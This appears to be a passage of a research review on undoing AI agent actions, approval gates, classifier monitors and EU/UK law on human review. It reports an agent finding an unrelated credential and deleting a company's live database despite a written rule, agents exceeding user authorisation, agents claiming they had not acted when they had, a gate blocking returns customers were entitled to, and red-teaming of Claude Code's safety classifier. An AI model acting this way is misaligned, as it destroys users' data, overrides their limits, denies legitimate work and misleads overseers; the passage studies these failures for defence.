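*Revisable by Design* questionably infers that if a fifth of an agent's tools have effects that are costly or impossible to undo, at least a fifth of its actions will too. This holds only if the agent uses those tools at least as often as the others. In the marketplace example, it would predict at least 200 such actions per 1,000 instead of eight. The share of tools with such effects shows how many labels a company has to get right, but the share of calls is a better guide to how many approval requests its clerks will face.

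### Restoring a saved copy

One way to undo a change is to save a copy, or snapshot, beforehand and restore it. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on text files that an agent had edited. Restoring the copy worked every time if nobody had changed the file since, but it always erased a colleague's work if the colleague had edited another part of the file after the agent.

They also tested two more careful methods. One restored the saved copy only if the file hadn't changed since the agent's edit. The other, a three-way merge, compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version to remove only the agent's edit. The merge worked when the agent's edit and the later one were in separate paragraphs. When both were on the same line, it left a person to decide which text to keep.

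Undo commands in other programs had similar problems. Git, which programmers use to track versions of their code, stores changes in batches called commits, and one of its commands undoes the latest commit. If a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, that command removed the colleague's commit from the project's history and left the agent's in place. If the agent had made its commit during a merge, which combines two versions of a project, the command restored the files but not Git's record of the unfinished merge.

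The SQLite database tests show that comparing the result of an undo with the starting point can miss lost work. In one test, an agent created a table, a colleague added a row to it, and the undo procedure deleted the table. This returned the database to its original state but destroyed the colleague's row. In another test, the database's ROLLBACK command did nothing because the agent's change had already been committed. A more selective undo, which restored the old value only if the row still held the agent's value, worked and left later changes alone.

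Whether closing a browser tab can be fully undone depends on the browser and the page. When Waghmare and Sufi reopened a closed tab, Chromium and Firefox recovered unsaved text from a plain text box but Safari didn't, and all three lost unsaved text from a rich-text editor. Waghmare and Sufi chose these small tests to probe particular claims, so the results don't show how often recovery fails in practice. People also made their changes one at a time, and simultaneous changes would be harder to handle. But the tests do show that an action isn't necessarily reversible just because an undo command exists.

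Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter test in *Lost in Recovery*. They continue the original task from the recovered state and check whether it still succeeds, because a hidden setting can differ even when the screen looks identical. They found that agents operating a computer by mouse and keyboard seldom went back to an earlier state on their own after an error. A separate recovery procedure, which told the agent what state to return to, raised the success rate more than tenfold. However, poor recovery attempts could push a task further off course.

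An agent's instructions can also need restoring. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026), researchers changed an agent's prompt and then tried to reverse the change. Reinstating a saved copy of the old prompt brought back the old behaviour. When they had an AI write an undo without seeing the old prompt, the old behaviour didn't return, although they tried only three closely related versions. Some changes in the paper altered the outcome of about one task in six while barely moving the average pass rate, so a company that checked only the average would have missed them.

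Restoring an agent can cause new damage. Suppose an agent refunds a buyer $80 and then crashes, and an engineer restores it from a snapshot taken before the refund. The restored agent has no record of the refund, so it sends another $80. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that several recent systems address this problem by keeping a separate record of the external actions an agent has already taken. One of them, ACRFence, also guards against "authority resurrection", in which a permission the agent has already used becomes usable again. But its record only helps with actions that someone has correctly identified as irreversible.

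### Compensating for an action

The marketplace can't restore a snapshot of a bank or a courier company, so it has to offset the first action with another, such as cancelling a delivery. Database researchers formalised this approach in 1987 as the saga, a long job divided into steps, each with its own compensating step. If the software books a courier, charges the buyer and then finds that the item is out of stock, it refunds the buyer and then cancels the courier.

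Recent agent systems automate the work of undoing actions. According to *POLAR*, SagaLLM writes the compensating steps when it plans the work, while STRATUS keeps a stack of completed actions that a separate agent can reverse. *Planarian* (2026) uses snapshots for the agent's local files and compensating actions for remote services. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that compensation works only if the compensating actions exist and succeed.

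Compensation is also useful when a user changes their mind. In *Revisable by Design*, an agent planned a dinner, a trip or a report, and the user revised the request partway through. The agent went back only as far as the first costly action that conflicted with the new request, compensated for it and continued from there. This discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps, compared with 11.41 for starting again, and the results were of similar quality. But the tools were simulated, so this is weak evidence about how well compensation works with real services, where an airline may refuse a refund.

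Software agents often can't determine whether there is anything to compensate for. Suppose an agent sends a payment company a request to refund $80, and the connection drops before a confirmation arrives. Trying again could give the buyer $160, while giving up could leave the buyer with nothing.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 12 business tasks, such as renewing a subscription or sending a wire transfer. The agents completed 83.5% of runs when nothing went wrong. On the tasks they could normally do, they succeeded in only 46.7% of runs when the confirmation of an action went missing. Agents that simply retried duplicated the action in 53.3% of all runs. The main study used two small, older models, but newer commercial models showed the same gap between normal work and recovery.

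The best remedy was a server that could detect repeated requests. If an agent attaches a unique reference to each request, such a server can tell when it has already handled one and avoid acting twice. On the three tasks where the server supported this, agents recovered every time and created no duplicates. On five tasks where it didn't, agents duplicated the action in all 400 runs, even with the reference attached. A private log of the agent's own requests barely helped, because it couldn't show whether the server had acted. The marketplace would therefore do better to choose a payment company that detects repeated requests than to tell its software to be careful.

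### Delays, soft deletion and staged release

Other methods leave time to cancel an action before it takes full effect. With delayed execution, the software waits before sending an email or a payment. With soft deletion, the marketplace hides a record immediately but keeps the data for a fixed period. Both help only if someone notices the mistake in time. If the marketplace keeps deleted records for 48 hours and a seller logs in once a week, the seller will usually find out too late.

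With staged release, the agent prepares a change that doesn't take effect until someone commits it. Safin and Balta call this write staging and give the example of an agent that creates a pending case note for a caseworker to amend or submit. A draft is easy to discard, whereas reversing a completed filing could require a formal cancellation or an appeal. Staging still depends on someone reading the draft, and a clerk who approves refunds by reflex will probably do the same with drafts.

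All these methods fail if the agent can get the same result another way. A 48-hour delay on the delete button doesn't protect the data if the agent can use another command to delete it immediately.

Researchers paid little attention to recovery until recently. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, found that only 27 of 435 works included a way to roll back changes, all from 2025 or later. None of the works surveyed reported how often recovery succeeded after data had become corrupted, or what resources it required.

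### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings and payments for car rental firms. The founder, Crane, described the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, published the next day. The agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with a login credential.

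The agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It searched for an access token, which works like a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also be used to delete volumes. The volume the agent deleted held PocketOS's live data. The deletion took a single command and, by Crane's account, nine seconds. Railway didn't ask for confirmation.

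PocketOS had told the agent in writing not to run destructive commands unless a user asked for them, but this rule didn't prevent the deletion. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system. This is weak evidence about the cause, because language models can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is the real one.

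PocketOS's backups disappeared as well. Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, and had warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Crane restored the newest copy he could find elsewhere, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers were arriving to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer clients had no accounts in the restored database, though the payment system was still billing them.

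In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account and agrees with Crane on the main point, that the token gave far more access than the work required. They disagree on whether PocketOS could have avoided this. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replied that tokens could be limited to one workspace or one project, but admitted that the setup screen didn't make the right choice obvious. Crane still has a point, because a token limited to one project isn't limited to web domains. Of the options Abdelwahab lists, only the one for outside apps acting on a user's behalf offered more detailed permissions.

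Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent's command went through an older route that had no such delay. According to Abdelwahab, that route also deleted the entries for the backups, which made them look unavailable. He added that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, even for customers who haven't set up their own backups.

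### What Railway recovered

Railway recovered the three months of data that early reports said PocketOS had permanently lost. The AI Incident Database's record repeats Crane's first account, in which the newest recoverable copy was three months old. Both sides later confirmed the recovery, and Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had all of its data back. Neither he nor Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said which copy the staff had used.

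PocketOS was without its recent data for about two days, most of which passed before Cooper spoke to Crane. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Cooper's team restored the data within 30 minutes of that conversation. Leib says Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, while Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) dates the post to Monday, 27 April, possibly because of a difference in time zones.

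It is also unclear when Cooper found out. Crane later said that Cooper had acted the moment he knew. But in the first post, Crane describes alerting Cooper on social media within ten minutes and quotes his reply that this shouldn't be possible. In the same post, Crane complains that Cooper hadn't responded publicly.

Another Railway customer had received a very different answer 11 days before the PocketOS deletion. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) describes using the same command to delete the wrong one of two volumes. The customer asked Railway whether any internal backup could help. An employee replied that the command deleted data immediately and permanently, but didn't mention disaster backups, and a bot later marked the request as solved.

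Perhaps no copy of that volume existed, or the employee didn't know how to get one. Crane's post, by contrast, had more than 6.8 million views by the end of the month. If recovery depends on reaching the chief executive, most customers should treat the data as lost. In the earlier case a person made the mistake, so the missing delay was dangerous before any AI agent used the command. An agent that searches for credentials and acts in seconds makes such gaps more dangerous.

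A single label for "delete volume" couldn't have captured how reversible this deletion was, because the same deletion could fall into three of Waghmare and Sufi's classes. If it had been made through the dashboard, PocketOS could have restored its own data for 48 hours, so it would have been close to R1. It was made through the older route, which made it R3 because recovery required Railway's staff. Without a disaster backup, it would have been R4.

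Even a complete recovery didn't undo the disruption to the car rental firms, which had served customers while records were missing, or give Crane back the lost days of work. Any bookings the firms entered between Friday and Sunday would also have been missing from a copy of Friday's database, so someone presumably had to merge them with the restored data, as with the colleague's edits in the file experiments.

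Other companies may not get their data back. In Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season and months of work.

### Keeping recovery out of the agent's reach

PocketOS had a rule against destructive commands, a separate test system and backups, but an agent with one token defeated all three. The agent could ignore the rule, the token worked on the live system as well as the test system, and the command that deleted the data also deleted the backups. A recovery route that the token couldn't destroy saved the company.

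This seems to conflict with Waghmare and Sufi's second condition, which requires the acting party to be able to restore the earlier state unaided. An agent that can reach a backup to restore it might also be able to delete it. The solution is to separate the two permissions. The marketplace could let its software read backups and restore records from them, but let only an engineer's account delete backups or shorten how long they are kept. The software must also have no way to find the engineer's credentials, or it could do what the PocketOS agent did.

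Railway has since made every deletion through its programming interface wait 48 hours, and it delays deleting the backups too. This is better than a warning on the dashboard because the server applies the delay however the command is sent. In sungkhum's forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, another customer reported adding a separate backup system as well, which seems sensible because a 48-hour delay doesn't help a company that discovers the loss on the third day.

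Railway's newer interface limits an agent to a fixed set of tools, but the agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far in arguing that an agent can't "go rogue" when it connects through this interface. Crane wanted a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. That would have stopped this deletion if the owner had read the message properly, and it would protect data even where backups are poor.

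Backups that the software can't reach have limits too. If the marketplace copies its database every night and the software deletes the database at five in the afternoon, the copy is missing most of that day's orders. A backup also can't take back a payment or an email that a customer has read. For those actions, the marketplace has to rely on drafts, delays and spending limits that the software can't change.

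## How a threshold decides which actions run

A gate is software that checks each action an agent proposes before the action runs. Suppose a buyer complains that a lamp arrived broken, and the marketplace's software agent proposes to hide the seller's listing and refund the buyer $80. The gate classifies each action by how someone could undo it, assigns the class a score and compares the score with a threshold.

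The gate runs the action, asks a person, delays the action so that someone can cancel it, or refuses it. After a refusal, the agent may look for another way to finish the task, so the gate has to check that attempt too.

### How POLAR scores an action

*POLAR*, a gate published in October 2026, follows these steps closely. Someone who knows the business first records how to undo each tool's effects. Each entry belongs to one of five tiers, which determine its score. In the formulas, *w* is that person's confidence in the entry, up to 1, and *loss* measures, from 0 to 1, what compensation fails to recover, such as a cancellation fee.

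| Tier | Marketplace example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses the action | Hiding a listing | *w* |
| The agent can reverse the action while a condition holds | Changing a price, if nobody has ordered yet | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool partly offsets the action | Refunding $80 | *w* × (1 − *loss*) |
| The action uses something up | Redeeming a single-use voucher | 0 |
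| The action has an effect outside the system | Emailing a buyer | 0 |

POLAR searches for a sequence of steps that would undo everything the agent has proposed, and gives that sequence the lowest score among its steps. It rejects any proposal whose sequence scores below 0.80. Suppose hiding the lamp's listing scores 1, and the refund has a *w* of 0.9 and a loss of 0.3, so it scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.63. If the agent proposes both steps together, the sequence scores 0.63 and POLAR rejects the proposal, although hiding the listing would have passed by itself.

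At a *w* of 0.9, a compensable action passes only if the loss is no more than about 0.11. The 979 recovery plans that POLAR accepted in one set of tests had only four scores: 0.81, 0.855, 0.99 and 1. Plans with the two lower scores made up nearly a third of the total, and all of those scores came from compensable actions. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 would therefore have excluded every compensable action.

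A score of 0.63 can also mean different things. The person who wrote the entry might be fairly sure that a refund loses 30% of its value, or might expect no loss but seriously doubt the entry. A manager could reasonably accept a known loss, but someone should check the entry if it is in doubt.

Scoring by the weakest step also ignores how losses add up. A refund with a loss of 0.1 scores 0.81 and passes, and so does every later refund with the same loss. POLAR totals the losses only to choose between recovery plans, so the marketplace would still need an hourly cap on refunds.

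### What happened when POLAR refused actions

The researchers tested POLAR with six AI models that handled requests from simulated customers of an airline, a retailer and a phone company. They attempted 150 runs for each combination of model and business. The mean task reward, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the model did its job, rose in 8 of the 18 combinations. Four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on airline requests. Five of the six did worse on retail requests, and one of them lost 0.24.

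The two models that did best without a gate got lower rewards with one in both the airline and retail tests. On airline tasks, the better of the two fell from 0.66 to 0.54. All six models tested are small or old compared with those available in late 2026, so these results are not encouraging for a company with a more capable agent. But six models are too few to predict how another model would do with a gate.

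In retail, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers are entitled to request. It gave them a score of zero because they have effects outside the system, regardless of whether the customer had asked for them. A gate based only on reversibility can therefore block an action the customer wants.

Reward doesn't measure prevented harm, and nobody labelled which of the 1,745 decisions that POLAR blocked were harmful. The airline gains may also have little to do with reversibility. One variant kept only the tier for exact reversal. The airline had no tools in that tier, so the gate blocked almost every change to a booking, but the reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same series of tests. Weak agents may have done better simply because the gate stopped them from acting.

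The researchers also tested an AI critic that judged each action without using the tiers. POLAR did better than the critic with all six airline agents, but the critic did better with five of six in retail and five of six at the phone company. Fixed rules and AI judgment seem to suit different kinds of work, and some gates combine them.

### Gates that use an AI judge

*Magentic-UI* combines developers' labels with an AI judge, sending an action to the judge only when its label leaves open whether it is irreversible. In a study with 12 users, six considered adding an item to a shopping cart too low-risk to need their approval. Several participants wanted to approve payments. Four wanted a third option besides approving or refusing, which suggests that a yes-or-no prompt can be too limited even when it appears at the right moment.

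Claude Code's auto mode replaces the human reviewer for most risky actions. In Anthropic's original design, the agent can read and search files without a check, and it can edit files inside the user's project because the user can review those changes later. Most other actions go to a classifier, which blocks those it flags as "irreversible, destructive, or aimed outside your environment", according to Anthropic's documentation.

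The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about it more carefully and makes the final decision. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might be persuasive but wrong. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. A person takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

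Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its own staff's sessions and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and let through 6.6% of the overreaching ones. Both stages together blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions but let through 17% of the overreaching ones. Because there were only 52 overreaching cases, the true miss rate for both stages together could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

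The value of the second stage depends on how much harm a missed action does. Suppose one action in 1,000 overreaches. Out of 100,000 actions, the second stage avoids about 8,100 needless blocks but lets through about ten more overreaching actions, or one for every 780 needless blocks avoided. If each needless block does 2 units of harm, the second stage is worthwhile only if the average missed action does less than about 1,560 units. That would be a reasonable assumption for most file changes, but a company might do better to use only the strict first stage for permanent deletions.

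In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a seller who asks the marketplace's software to "tidy up my shop" hasn't agreed to lose their sales history. POLAR blocks returns that customers request because it doesn't take consent into account. Auto mode does, but it sometimes treats a vague request as consent to more than the user agreed to.

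Telling the checker exactly what the user has authorised may help more than using a better model. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on actions beyond what the user had authorised. Claude Code missed 67% of these actions, Codex 92% and Qwen Code 80%. When the checkers were given a statement of what the user had authorised, the miss rates fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20–26% for Codex and 20% for Qwen Code. The checkers also blocked fewer legitimate actions.

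Switching to a stronger model from the same company did not reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. It reduced them for Claude Code only because the new model refused to give a verdict, and the product blocks any action without one. The Claude Code results cover only 24 overreaching actions, a different set from Anthropic's 52, so the 67% and 17% aren't directly comparable. The benefit also depends on someone writing a correct statement.

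### Auto mode since August 2026

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on most individual and team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that this applies to every plan from version 2.1.283. As a result, an AI model is now the first, and often the only, reviewer of risky actions for many users.

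Anthropic justified the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester received a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

A second check by the testers would have added very little. Auto mode missed 116 of the commands, and the testers stopped six of those. Together, auto mode and the testers would have caught 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

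The testers did much worse than the people in Yan's experiment, who blocked about 60% of overreaching actions. But overreaching actions were common in that experiment, while these testers saw only one dangerous command in a session. The testers also had no work of their own at stake. The test may also overstate how well auto mode works, because the classifier had made most of its mistakes in judging consent, and there is little doubt about consent when a plainly dangerous command was never requested.

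Real sessions show a similar pattern, but the data are harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users mostly chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The data also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often either mode causes harm overall.

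Users seem to pay more attention to some requests than to others. In Claude Code, they reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Some of those rejections must reflect preferences rather than safety concerns. Even so, a clerk might review a plan to close 40 accounts more carefully than 40 separate requests.

Anthropic has also made the gate depend more on context. Before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, the classifier now receives information on whether any such work exists. The classifier is designed never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside party, which cannot be undone. This amounts to a refusal threshold for disclosures. Users who want to send such material must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

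Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, spent two weeks looking for attacks that the classifier missed. After Anthropic made changes in response, the miss rate on these artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Better coverage without fewer requests

A threshold is supposed to direct human attention to the actions that need it. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by replaying 2,158 recorded runs of one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see where different gates would have paused for human approval. The agent encountered planted malicious instructions in 949 of the runs. They could identify the action responsible in 29 successful attacks.

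The gate sorts actions into classes R0 to R4 and requires confirmation for anything from R2 upwards. It would have required confirmation for all 29 of those actions, while a simpler rule covering every action that changes something would have caught 18. But all 11 extra cases depend on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak once the agent has read data. When such visits were treated as ordinary reading, the gate also caught 18.

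The gate did not reduce the number of approval requests. On 1,209 harmless runs, it would have made 1,904 requests, compared with 1,895 under the simpler rule. That is more than one request for every five actions, far above the 0.8% of agent actions that Anthropic estimated to be irreversible. The main reason is probably that the gate also requires approval for actions that are compensable or hard to recover from. A company that wants to save its reviewers' attention needs a higher threshold, or a budget within which the software can make refunds without approval.

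Asking less often can also mean missing more harmful actions. Asking only about high-severity actions would have produced 1,087 requests but covered just nine of the 29 harmful actions.

A request for approval stops a wrong action only if the reviewer refuses it. If reviewers caught 60% of wrong actions, as in Yan's experiment, they would stop about 17 of the 29 wrong actions with Waghmare and Sufi's gate and 11 with the simpler rule. If they caught 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, they would stop about four and two. The gate would lose most of its advantage if reviewers were inattentive. The replay can't show how real reviewers would have responded, or what the agent would have done after a refusal.

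### Whether agents stop themselves

A gate would matter less if agents reliably recognised when to stop. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is fine to carry out, while the other differs in a single detail that should make the agent refuse or ask for clarification. An agent scores only if it handles both correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses gets zero.

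The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 59.5% of the pairs correctly. On average, the models were right 80.6% of the time when they should have acted, but only 59.1% when they should have stopped. Being good at the tasks did not make a model better at stopping.

The models were no more likely to stop correctly when an action would change something. They did so in 58.5% of those tasks, compared with 61.8% of tasks that only required information. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before flagging that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the cases where an agent should have stopped, it acted and then told the user that it hadn't. Because such reports can be false, a company needs a log of what its agents do.

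Some problems appeared only during the task. In 74% of the failures involving such problems, the agent had already received the information that should have stopped it. Some students in the life-support simulation failed in a similar way, opening all the necessary readings but still accepting the wrong diagnosis.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stay within what a user has authorised, using 286 tasks built from 44 real cases of overreach. In one example, a user asks which emails to delete, and the agent deletes some of them. Four more recent models exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model, its settings and the software around it.

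Agents overreached at about the same rate with low reasoning effort (19.3%) as with high effort (19.1%). They overreached in 17.9% of runs when doing so would cause direct harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. The rate was higher under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than in response to malicious instructions (17.6%), so a gate designed only to stop attackers would miss much of the overreach.

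Agents overreached in 14.0% of the runs where they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. Asking may have helped, but the agents chose when to ask, so the runs where they asked may have differed in other ways. The simulated user also refused every overreaching proposal, which a busy clerk might not do.

None of these rates applies to ordinary work, because the researchers built the tasks around known failures. *SNARE* (2026) found a similar rate, 19.51%, among coding agents given harmless tasks, but it also used scenarios designed to bring out overreach. Zhang and colleagues may have missed some overreach, since they counted only the kinds they had specified for each task.

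Clear instructions can make a large difference. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave Claude Code the same tasks with and without a statement of what the user had permitted. The agent overreached in 17.1% of runs without the statement and in none with it. The researchers argue that tests containing such statements make agents look better than they are, because the agent doesn't have to work out the limits itself. This is a good reason for a company to write the limits down, but a written rule didn't stop PocketOS's agent, so instructions can't replace a gate.

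### Criteria besides reversibility

The wrongful closure before Christmas is a reason to consider more than reversibility. Ghanem adds four criteria: how severe the harm would be if the action is wrong, whether a competent person has time to review it, whether an independent check exists, and whether an outsider could manipulate the information behind the decision.

Under his rule, software can act entirely alone only if the action can be undone automatically and quickly, a mistake would do little harm, an independent check exists, and outsiders have little influence. If the action fails one of these conditions, the software can still act within limits set by an accountable person, while people watch and audit a sample. It can also act under the same limits and oversight when there is no time for human review, if the action is easy to undo or can be independently verified.

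The Christmas closure fails at least two conditions, because it could badly hurt the seller and a rival could trigger it with false complaints. There is also time to ask a clerk. But the rule would let the software put a one-hour hold on a suspicious withdrawal, because there may be no time for review and the hold is easy to lift.

Ghanem wrote the rule for software security, and it can be harsh in some emergencies. It would have forbidden an automatic Patriot launch, because a launch is irreversible and there was very little independent evidence. Not firing would have been right for the Tornado but possibly fatal if the target had been a missile. The rule also leaves each organisation to decide what counts as high or low, so a company could set those levels to suit itself.

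An independent check is harder to obtain than it looks, because two AI models may make the same mistakes. Ghanem measures this with a ratio, *ρ*. It compares how often a checker misses the agent's own errors with how often it misses errors from another source. If *w* is the share of actions that are wrong and *m* is the checker's miss rate on errors from elsewhere, then:

share of actions that are wrong and missed = *w* × *m* × *ρ*

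Suppose 5% of the software's actions are wrong and the checker normally misses 10% of errors. If the two fail independently, *ρ* is 1 and 0.5% of actions are both wrong and missed. If the checker misses this software's errors three times as often, or 30% of the time, the share rises to 1.5%. Testing the checker on errors from other sources would then understate its miss rate for this software by a factor of three.

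Auto mode raises the concern that the classifier might share the agent's blind spots, because both are Claude models. In Anthropic's first tests, the classifier missed 17% of real overreaching actions by Claude but only 5.7% of artificial attempts to leak data. Shared blind spots may not explain this difference, because the two sets contained different kinds of action.

Using models from different companies helps, though they are often trained on much of the same public data. Ghanem cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. He prefers conventional programs where they can do the job, because they don't share a language model's tendencies. The marketplace could use a short program to compare each refund with the price on the order. The program couldn't check whether the lamp was broken,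 but it would always stop an $800 refund for an $80 lamp.

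## What the law requires of human review

Companies mostly set their own thresholds, but European law requires human involvement in some automated decisions, whether or not they are reversible. The main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It covers decisions that software makes on its own and that have legal or "similarly significant" effects on a person. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and hiring without human intervention.

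Article 22 allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them, or when the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to have a human intervene, give their own side and contest the decision. An organisation can therefore involve a human before the decision takes effect or, if one of these exceptions applies, provide one afterwards to anyone who asks.

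If the marketplace's software closes a self-employed seller's account for suspected fraud, Article 22 of the GDPR very probably applies, because the seller loses income. It probably doesn't apply to a decision about an $80 refund. The GDPR protects only individuals, so a seller trading as a limited company would have no rights under Article 22.

### Scores that other people rely on

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made it much harder for a company to avoid Article 22 by letting software produce a score and leaving the decision to someone else. The case is usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its clients made the decisions.

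The CJEU ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not get an explanation, because the agency would not have to give one and the bank generally would not know how the score worked. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains.

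Under the ruling, a score stays within Article 22 even if a bank employee passes on its result. But the judges set no figure for "strongly", and a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that reviewers are deferring to the score, because a careful reviewer would also agree with an accurate score nearly every time. The ruling also concerned a score that one organisation passed to another. If the marketplace's own clerks approve closures proposed by its own software, the dispute would be about whether their approval was real.

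### The UK's rules since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with new rules, fully in force since 5 February 2026. Organisations can now generally automate significant decisions if they tell people about the decisions, let them respond, provide human intervention and allow a challenge. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, describing this as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

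Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. Organisations also can't automate significant decisions if their legal basis for using the data is a "recognised legitimate interest", a public-interest purpose that the law approves in advance.

A British marketplace could therefore close a seller's account first and have a clerk review the decision only if the seller appeals. A later review may be acceptable if the clerk can reopen the account the next morning. It is little use if the software has permanently deleted the seller's records, but the new rules do not distinguish between these cases.

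Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can specify in regulations what counts as meaningful. The ICO says in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (31 March 2026), that the reviewer must understand the system's limits, consider the relevant data and have the authority to change the result, all before the decision takes effect. Every decision needs this review, so spot checks aren't enough. A manager who looks at clocking-in data before warning an employee about lateness would be meaningfully involved.

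The test for the intelligence services is much weaker. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would apparently not count as entirely automated if an officer could object to it but approves everything by reflex.

Police forces can withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but someone must then meaningfully reconsider the decision as soon as is reasonably practicable. This rule is stricter than the general one in that the reconsideration is required even if the affected person doesn't ask for it.

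The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. The ICO concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, sets duties that depend on what a system is for. Its strictest general rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those used for hiring, credit scoring or deciding on public benefits. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*).

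Article 14 mentions automation bias by name. In the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a developer must enable overseers to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on the system. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits and detect anomalies. myctrl.tools' *Art. 14 Human Oversight* lists the powers they need, including the power to disregard an output and to stop the system.

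The power to stop a system would have helped at Knight Capital, where nobody had a procedure for disconnecting a server. Awareness of automation bias is a weaker protection, since Skitka's training on it reduced only commission errors. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A regulator could argue that oversight isn't "effective" if it rarely catches errors, but a developer could answer that it had supplied the warnings and the stop button.

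The rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database, is much more specific. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. *EU AI Act human oversight* says this is the only place where the Act prescribes a number of people. It also stresses that they must check independently, so a second person who just countersigns doesn't count.

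Two people who each catch 60% of wrong matches will together catch 84% if their mistakes are unrelated, but if they overlook the same matches, the second person adds nothing, much as in Skitka's experiment with pairs. The rule also has exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers requiring two people disproportionate. In these areas, a false match could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

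### How Article 7 treats reversibility

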